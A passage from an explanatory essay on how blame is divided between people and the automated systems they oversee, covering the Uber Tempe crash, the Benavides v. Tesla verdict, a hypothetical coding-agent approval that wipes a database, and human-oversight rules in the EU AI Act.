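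Operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, and Elish does not deny it. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She concludes that operators are most exposed to blame just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the system.

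Elish chose these cases to illustrate her idea, so they can't be used to estimate how often the wrong person is blamed. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Her idea is most useful as a reason to check what the operator could have done before accepting "human error" as an explanation.

### Five questions for either duty

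The same five questions work for both duties, but a "yes" means something different for each.

| Question | Supervision | Receptivity | Who answers for a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone told them which duty they held? | They knew they had to find problems themselves | They knew which signals to answer, and that the system would handle the rest | The employer or seller |
| Could they perceive the problem? | Someone who had watched for that long could still see it | A signal could reach them during any activity the rules allowed | The designer, and whoever set the hours |
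| Could they understand it? | They knew what the system couldn't handle | The signal, or a quick look, showed what was wrong | The designer and the trainer |
| Could they act in time? | The time from the first visible sign was long enough | The time from the signal was long enough | The designer |
| Could they refuse without penalty? | They could switch the system off or end their shift | They could reject an unclear request or decline more machines | The employer |

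A single "no" means the person could not have done the duty. The operators at Three Mile Island could not perceive the water level. The Air France pilots could hear the stall warning, but its behaviour made the situation very hard to understand.

The answers should describe what ordinary people can do under the conditions of the job. Safety managers sometimes ask whether an equally trained colleague would have done the same. If eight colleagues in ten would also have failed, replacing the person who failed won't prevent the next accident. Investigators should also judge from what the person could see at the time, since it is easy to tell afterwards which gauge mattered.

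Five yeses establish that the person could have done the duty. They don't establish that nobody else was at fault, as two crashes show.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the driver's seat. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, classifies the car as Level 3 and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That would be the right question about a receptive user, who has to answer the car's requests, but Vasquez was a test driver whose job was to supervise the car.

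The operator had been told what her duty was. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes at least three weeks of training, in which operators learned to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Uber banned them from using phones while operating a car and could fire them for doing so.

Vasquez could also have perceived the danger. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds. But she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds, and for most of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole drive. According to Fox News (2023), her lawyers said that while the show played, she was looking at a messaging app Uber's employees used.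 If so, she was still not watching the road, but Uber would have to explain why an operator driving alone had messages to read.

It is harder to judge whether the operator could have understood the situation, because the car gave her so little help. Its software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the history of her movement each time the classification changed. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators routinely met them. When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and did not alert the operator. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. Even a watchful operator would have had to judge, without any signal from the car, whether it had detected Herzberg.

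There was still enough time for someone who was watching:

time for an attentive operator to notice and begin to respond: 2 to 4 seconds

time left when Vasquez looked up: about 1 second

time left when the car's alert sounded: 0.2 seconds

These times show why the duty has to be clear before anyone judges the person. Someone supervising the car could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but someone waiting for the alert could not. If Uber had told Vasquez that she only needed to respond to alerts, blaming her would have been indefensible.

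The NTSB found no sign that Uber punished operators for taking control. A memo the month before the crash had reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined, and Vasquez had called in sick two days before the crash. However, Uber did not give employees a formal way to request a halt to testing over safety concerns until after the crash.

Vasquez could therefore have done her duty, and she deserves some of the blame. Uber also deserves a large share. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more test cars. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other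 three.

The most damaging evidence against Uber concerns phone use. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible breach. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and with so little checking it should have expected that there were more. Uber was relying on operators to watch the road when it had good evidence that some of them weren't.

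NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Its findings do not assign legal blame. The only person prosecuted was Vasquez, the operator, who was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). In 2019, the prosecutor who reviewed Uber's conduct had found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which settled with Herzberg's family.

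### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury can divide the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

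McGee has little excuse under this audit. He was supervising a Level 2 car, and anyone looking ahead could have seen the end of the road and understood what it meant. Nothing stopped him from switching Autopilot off or pulling over to find his phone. Tesla also maintained that his foot was on the accelerator, overriding the car's control of its speed. The only real doubt is whether he understood his duty. Tesla told drivers to stay attentive, but the NTSB has warned that names such as "Autopilot" can add to public confusion about what a car can do.

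In August 2025, the jury nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible and left the rest with McGee. Tesla's bill came to far more than a third of the damages:

$243 million in total − $200 million in punitive damages = $43 million

$43 million ÷ 33% ≈ $130 million in compensation for the crash as a whole

Tesla owed its share of the compensation plus all of the punitive damages. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury was instructed on gross negligence, which means conduct so reckless that it amounts to a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The jurors evidently thought McGee was mainly responsible for the crash and Tesla had knowingly taken a risk with drivers like him.

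Tesla could hardly claim that the risk was new. In 2017, well before McGee dropped his phone, the NTSB asked six makers of Level 2 cars to find better ways to detect disengaged drivers and alert them. The request followed a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016.

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). After the verdict, it asked for a new trial or a much smaller award, arguing in part that one reckless driver's crash did not prove that the company had recklessly disregarded human life (CarComplaints, *Benavides v. Tesla*). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups filed a brief supporting reversal (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides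 v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*).

WSHB, a defence-side law firm, calls the verdict the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla had settled many similar cases or got them dismissed. One jury's division of fault does not bind later juries, and the appeal could still overturn it.

### The command a developer approved

Software agents create the same problem for developers who approve their commands. Suppose an agent trying to fix a failing test asks to run a script called "reset_env.sh". It is the developer's sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. She approves it, and the script wipes a live customer database because a settings file pointed to the wrong server. The company records in its incident report that a developer authorised the command.

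| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Had anyone told her which duty she held? | Partly. Her instructions said to "review the agent's actions", but not to open every script |
| Could she perceive the problem? | No. The prompt showed the script's name, not its contents or the server |
| Could she understand it? | Only by reading the script and the settings file |
| Could she act in time? | Yes. The agent would have waited all day |
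| Could she refuse without penalty? | Formally, yes, but her manager counts the tasks she finishes |

The incident report blames the developer for approving something the prompt didn't show. It looks fair at first because she had unlimited time and could have refused. The better questions are why an agent fixing tests could reach live customer data and why the server's name wasn't in the prompt.

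If the prompt had read "delete the production customer database", the developer could have perceived and understood the danger, and she should answer for approving it. But Anthropic's test with planted commands limits how much blame her employer can put on her. At the testers' rate, nearly nine in ten developers would approve such a prompt, and she would face an inquiry only because she had access to live data. An employer that relies on approvals after seeing that figure has accepted most of the risk itself.

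### The case for blaming the person anyway

The people in these cases accepted their duties. Vasquez took the job and the training, and had driven the same test route 73 times. Passengers, patients and pedestrians rely on people to do dull jobs carefully, and a duty that lapsed whenever it became boring would not protect them. Having one person in command also means everyone knows who must act in an emergency.

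Some of these people were also plainly negligent. Research on attention explains why someone might miss something after watching a screen for half an hour. It doesn't explain Vasquez's conduct, because her phone was streaming about three minutes before the car entered a public road, too early for her vigilance to have worn out. Describing her as a victim of bad design would be unfair to operators who put their phones away.

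The argument from incentives is also strong. If the manufacturer always pays, drivers have less reason to watch the road, and manufacturers have more reason to withdraw features that help careful drivers. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way.

These arguments refute the idea that the person beside a machine is innocent by default, but they don't show that the person should carry all the blame. Accepting a duty binds someone only to what a person can do, which can't include reading a gauge that isn't there. One party's negligence also doesn't cancel another's. The Benavides jury split the fault, assigning most of it to McGee.

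The incentives also affect companies. Fear of prosecution may stop an operator from choosing to watch television, but it can do little to prevent a lapse the operator doesn't notice. Uber could influence all 254 of its operators in Tempe at once. If the law holds only the operator responsible for a crash, a company can save a salary by removing the second crew member, at little risk to itself.

Uber's changes after the crash show what it could have done earlier. By the time it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped holding back its own system's brakes, and limited tests to 25 mph. None of these changes needed new technology. Uber also ran a simulation in which newer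 software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but this was an easy test because Uber had already studied the crash.

Designers can also avoid giving people a role they can't perform. Elish notes that Google moved its self-driving programme away from cars that hand control to a person at the hardest moments, after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve the handover problem. She suggests that certification cover how the person and the machine work together. An autopilot that disconnects safely in the laboratory but leaves ordinary pilots confused would then fail.

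### When the law requires a human overseer

A human overseer can also make a flawed system easier to approve, as Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many policies let governments use algorithms to make decisions about people on condition that a human oversees or controls the final decision. These policies assume that the human will catch the algorithm's errors. If people can't do that, Green argues, the overseer's presence reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing its flaws.

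Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that wrongly rejects one in ten eligible people. After critics object, the agency promises that a caseworker will check every rejection. If caseworkers reverse only a tenth of the wrongful rejections, nine in every hundred eligible people are still denied benefits. But the software now has official approval, and a caseworker has signed each wrongful rejection that remains.

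Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow the algorithm. This would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones, and a caseworker who reverses a few wrongful rejections is better than none. But he is right to demand evidence, because the safeguard's value depends on how many errors the caseworkers find.

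Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most prominent legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the circumstances, the provider must make it possible for overseers to:

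- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

The organisation using the system has duties too. Article 26 requires it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

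The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these rules from August 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, and most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category.

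Article 14 meets part of Green's criticism, because it puts the main burden on the provider and requires oversight to be effective. It also covers much of the audit, including perception, understanding and the power to refuse. But it doesn't address whether overseers have enough time, or whether they must watch continuously or wait for an alert. On automation bias, it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it, and awareness is a weak defence. Some of the Volvo drivers hit the obstacle despite their class on the car's limits.

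A provider could try to satisfy Article 14 with a manual, a stop button and a training slide. Regulators should instead ask for the results of a trial in which the people who will do the job work a normal-length shift that includes planted errors. If they miss most of the errors, the provider has to change the system or the role before anyone can fairly blame the overseer.
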